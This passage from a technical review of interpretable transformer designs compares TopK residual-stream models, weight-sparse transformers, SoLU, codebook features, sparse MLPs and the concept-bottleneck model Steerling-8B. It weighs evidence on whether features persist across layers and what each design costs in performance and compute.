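A neuron that fires on only one token scores 0. In the 24-layer models, neurons in the ordinary version scored 9.3 to 9.5 in the early layers, while those in the TopK version scored 6 to 7 in all the sparse layers. If the score uses natural logarithms, 9.4 corresponds to activation spread evenly over about 12,000 tokens, and 6.5 to about 670.

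*Semantic entropy* is meant to show whether a neuron's strongest tokens are related in meaning. It is computed by taking the cosine between the embeddings of each pair of these tokens, sorting the cosines into a histogram with 1,000 bins, and finding the histogram's entropy. The TopK models scored 3.0 to 3.7, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the ordinary ones. But the score measures only how much the cosines vary, so ten unrelated words whose cosines are all close to zero could score as low as ten synonyms.

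The ordinary model is also an easy baseline to beat, because its coordinates are arbitrary mixtures. The latents of an SAE trained on that model would be a better comparison. Neither score compares layers, so a neuron that responds to "work" at layer 5 and to "river" at layer 15 could score well at both layers.

### How much of the persistence follows from the skip connection

The evidence for persistence across layers comes from one neuron, coordinate 894, which responds to the token "work" at layer 22. Takahashi and colleagues followed this coordinate through the layers and training. Up to about step 1,000, it responded selectively to "work" only in the lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all of them. The researchers conclude that the neuron, once formed, corresponds to a single dimension of the residual stream across all layers.

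Part of this is true by definition, since they followed only coordinate 894. The coordinate could have stopped responding to "work" at some layers, but the architecture makes that unlikely. Suppose the embedding gives "work" a value of 5 on coordinate 894, and the 64th largest coordinate is about 2 at every layer. The skip connection copies the 5 to the next layer, and TopK keeps it because it is well above 2. Unless the layers together subtract more than 3, the coordinate stays selective for "work" at every layer, even if no layer uses it.

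"Work" is an easy case because the token itself supplies the information. A feature such as "this token is inside a quotation" would be a harder test, because some layer has to compute it first. The timing is also hard to interpret, because coordinates outside the top 64 still passed at 75% of their strength at step 1,000. The response may have spread to later layers because of the growing sparsity or because of further training.

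The result is still informative, because a later layer could have cleared coordinate 894 and used it for something else, as the heads that Janiak and colleagues studied cleared an earlier head's output. One could measure how often this happens by listing the strongest examples of all 2,048 coordinates at several depths and counting how many coordinates keep their meaning. One could also repeat, on a TopK model's neurons, the measurement that Lawson and colleagues made with their shared SAE, whose latents were active at only a few layers on any one token. If the neurons also switched off after a layer or two, a badly trained dictionary could not be the reason.

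Takahashi and colleagues tested whether single neurons affect the output. Adding a constant to coordinate 894 at layer 22 led the model to write about a power plant and a huge engine, and boosting a neuron for numbers produced a string of number words. These few examples show that the neurons have an effect, although the text is often barely coherent. They do not show whether the same coordinate has the same effect at different layers.

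### What a sparse stream costs

These are the results for the largest models, with 24 layers and 2,048 coordinates. Accuracies are in percent.

| Measure | Ordinary | TopK |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, held-out training text | 9.33 | 11.63 |
| Perplexity, WikiText | 11.73 | 21.98 |
| Accuracy, LAMBADA | 38.81 | 35.11 |
| Accuracy, ARC-Easy | 64.06 | 32.62 |
| Accuracy, ARC-Challenge | 29.52 | 21.42 |
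| Accuracy, HellaSwag | 37.49 | 27.90 |
| Accuracy, WinoGrande | 53.20 | 52.33 |
| Accuracy, OpenBookQA | 25.40 | 27.80 |

In Takahashi and colleagues' own results, the constraint halves accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. This contradicts their statements that the constraint "does not materially degrade language-model performance" and that accuracies differ by just a few points. Guessing would score about 25% on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, so the TopK model has lost most of the ability that these tests measure. It scores about as well as the ordinary model on WinoGrande and OpenBookQA, but the ordinary model is close to guessing on both.

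An ordinary 8-layer model of the same width has a perplexity of 11.22, slightly better than the 24-layer TopK model. Going from 8 to 24 layers lowers perplexity by 1.89 in the ordinary model but by only 0.69 in the TopK model. This may be because each sparse layer can pass on only 64 values, which limits how much later layers can build on earlier ones.

A wider stream recovers some of the lost performance. In the 8-layer TopK model, perplexity fell from 16.13 with 1,024 coordinates to 10.16 with 4,096, but did not improve further at 8,192. The wider models also need more computation, so they don't show that sparsity has no drawbacks.

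### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) make the connections sparse in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, they gradually reduce how many weights they keep. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A neuron can then read from or write to only a few coordinates of the stream, so spreading a concept over many coordinates would use up connections needed elsewhere. They also limit activations, but much more mildly, keeping one in four wherever a component reads or writes.

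The OpenAI team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when everything outside it was held at its average activation. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit but leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

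The circuit for quotation marks is better evidence of persistence than the "work" neuron. The first layer's MLP writes to two coordinates. One marks any opening quotation mark, and the other is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head at layer 10 uses the marker to find the opening quote, then copies the quote type to predict the closing one. The model performs the task almost perfectly with everything outside this circuit frozen, so the features keep their directions until layer 10 and no layer in between has to refresh them. But freezing the other components also prevents them from interfering with these coordinates, so the test does not rule out interference in normal use.

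Lindsey and colleagues left open whether several layers build a feature together or later layers amplify what an earlier one wrote. A circuit for counting nested brackets provides some evidence, because the attention heads of layers 2 and 3 both write the nesting depth to coordinate 1249. Removing layer 3's contribution raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 0.004 nats per token (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). Replacing it with a linear function of layer 2's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007. Layer 3 therefore mostly amplifies what layer 2 wrote, with one head copying the existing signal and another recomputing the depth from scratch.

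Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers predict a failure. The circuit averages the opening brackets over the whole context, so the signal should weaken as a list gets longer. The full model did choose the wrong closing bracket on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is modest evidence that the ordinary models compute nesting in a similar way.

These examples are favourable, since the team chose the three tasks for their apparent simplicity. Each took about a day of a researcher's time. Only some units in the quotation circuit have the same meaning across all the training text. Individual weights may be easier to interpret too. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

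The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast because they multiply large solid blocks of numbers, so setting most weights to zero saves little time when the remaining ones are scattered. Gao and colleagues do not expect the approach ever to match ordinary models in efficiency.

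They therefore also train sparse models to imitate existing dense ones. At each layer, a *bridge* translates between the two models' activations, and training rewards the pair for predicting text well when some layers come from one model and some from the other. In a pair of 4-layer models, changing the sparse model's coordinate for quote type and translating that change into the dense model sharply raised the probability of the other kind of quotation mark.

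Bridges could also help measure direction drift in ordinary models. If a coordinate of the sparse model keeps its meaning across layers, researchers can compare the dense directions that the bridges assign to it at each layer. But each layer's bridge is trained separately, so differences between bridges would cause some apparent drift, as happens with separately trained SAEs.

### Sparse units inside each layer

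Other designs leave the residual stream dense and make the parts inside a layer easier to read. The earliest of them, the *softmax linear unit* (SoLU), replaces the activation function in the MLP:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

In SoLU, large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A signal spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size, which encourages the model to give a feature its own neuron. In models with up to 40 layers, evaluators who did not know which model they were looking at could quickly suggest a meaning for about 60% of SoLU neurons, compared with 35% of ordinary ones. At 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the difference was smaller, with 42% for SoLU neurons and 33% for ordinary ones.

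On its own, SoLU made models perform like ones 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after it restored performance, probably because this lets the model keep using features that are nearly invisible in the neurons' activations. SoLU shrinks a feature that is spread over many neurons, but the normalisation can scale it up again. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their measure of interpretability, because the examples that activate a neuron most strongly may share a meaning that weaker ones lack. Designing a model around an interpretability score therefore risks improving the score without making the model easier to understand.

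In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) fine-tuned an existing model so that the output of each attention head or MLP became the sum of a few vectors from a learned list, or *codebook*. The model uses the k vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the original output, and each vector is either fully on or off. Turning on the vectors for a topic usually made the model write about it. For example, the share of texts that mentioned video games rose from 2.5% to 75%.

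Every layer has its own codebooks, so codes still have to be matched across layers. In one experiment, a small model learned to predict the movements of a machine with 100 states, and each of its last three MLPs developed separate codes for those states. Replacing one state's codes with another's in all the MLPs changed the prediction almost completely to the new state, while doing so in only one MLP had much less effect. The model seems to store the state redundantly, under unrelated code numbers at different layers. The simplicity of this version also reduced the share of valid moves in its output from 96.8% to 63.7%.

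Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, apply TopK to the neurons inside each MLP. Their main model has five layers, trains on children's stories, and uses 8 of 8,192 neurons per layer for each token. They test a neuron by having a language model describe the examples that activate it most strongly, then use that description to predict which new examples will activate it. These predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The ordinary model needed only an eighth as many MLP neurons to reach that loss.

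Neuron 500 in one MLP has no special connection to neuron 500 in the next, so this design makes features sparser within a layer but no more stable across layers. It is mainly useful here for testing dictionaries, because the researchers know exactly which vectors each MLP adds to the stream. They trained an SAE on one MLP's output, with the correct numbers of total and active latents. On average, the SAE decoder direction closest to a true vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.465 with it, where the closest of 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions would be at about 0.24. A transcoder for the same MLP reached 0.709.

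Even under these ideal conditions, an SAE recovers many of the true directions poorly. Such errors could account for much of the disagreement between SAEs from two layers of an ordinary model. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that crosscoders may recover a model's features more reliably too. Testing this on features that span several layers would require a model with known features in its residual stream, which this model lacks.

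### Concept layers

A *concept bottleneck model*, a design from 2020, first predicts a set of human-labelled concepts and then computes its answer from those concepts alone. Guide Labs' Steerling-8B applies a looser version of this idea to language, using unlabelled concepts and a remainder alongside the labelled ones. In the release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), the company reports training it on 1.35 trillion tokens, far more than the other designs here used.

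The labels apply to passages, so they do not show which token expresses a concept. If kₜ is the model's estimate that a concept is active at token t, the Guide Labs researchers compute the probability that it occurs somewhere in the passage as

1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

and train this to match the label. An estimate of 0.1 at each of 20 tokens gives a probability of 0.88 for the passage. The model can therefore satisfy a label without activating the concept strongly at any single token, which makes it harder to say which inputs activate it.

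A forum post about *Steerling-8B* raises the objection that the concepts could look interpretable without driving the model's decisions. But every active concept contributes directly to the output scores, although concept leakage can make its label incomplete. Since the concept module reads only the final vector, it doesn't directly constrain a concept's direction at earlier layers. That direction could change at every layer, as long as it matches the one the module reads by the last layer.

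### Performance and compute compared

The best way to compare these designs is to find the ordinary model that reaches about the same loss as each one. Differences in nats per token are less comparable because the models use different text and tokenizers. For the TopK model, the difference is ln(11.63/9.33), or about 0.22 nats per token.

| Design and largest model | Same units at every layer? | Loss compared with an ordinary counterpart | Ordinary model with similar loss | Compute or size cost |
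|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK language model, about 1 billion parameters | Yes, but their meaning can change | +0.22 nats | Slightly better with a third of the layers | A TopK step in most layers, plus any extra width |
| Weight-sparse transformer, tens of millions of nonzero weights | Yes, but their meaning can change | No single figure | One that uses 1/100 to 1/1,000 of the compute | 100–1,000 times the compute for similar ability |
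| SoLU with extra normalisation, 50 billion parameters | No | Mostly within 0.01 nats | Same size to within 5% | Training less than 1% slower |
| Codebooks on attention heads, 410 million parameters | No | +0.33 nats | 160 million parameters | Fine-tuning and a codebook search at every head |
| Codebooks on MLPs, best version, 410 million parameters | No | +0.16 nats | Between 160 and 410 million parameters | Fine-tuning and a codebook search at every MLP |
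| Sparse Transformer, 5 layers | No | About equal to a narrower model | One with an eighth of the MLP neurons | 8 times as many MLP neurons |
| Steerling-8B, 8 billion parameters | Concepts only after the last layer | No matched 8-billion-parameter model | Unknown | Concept module makes up 4% of parameters |
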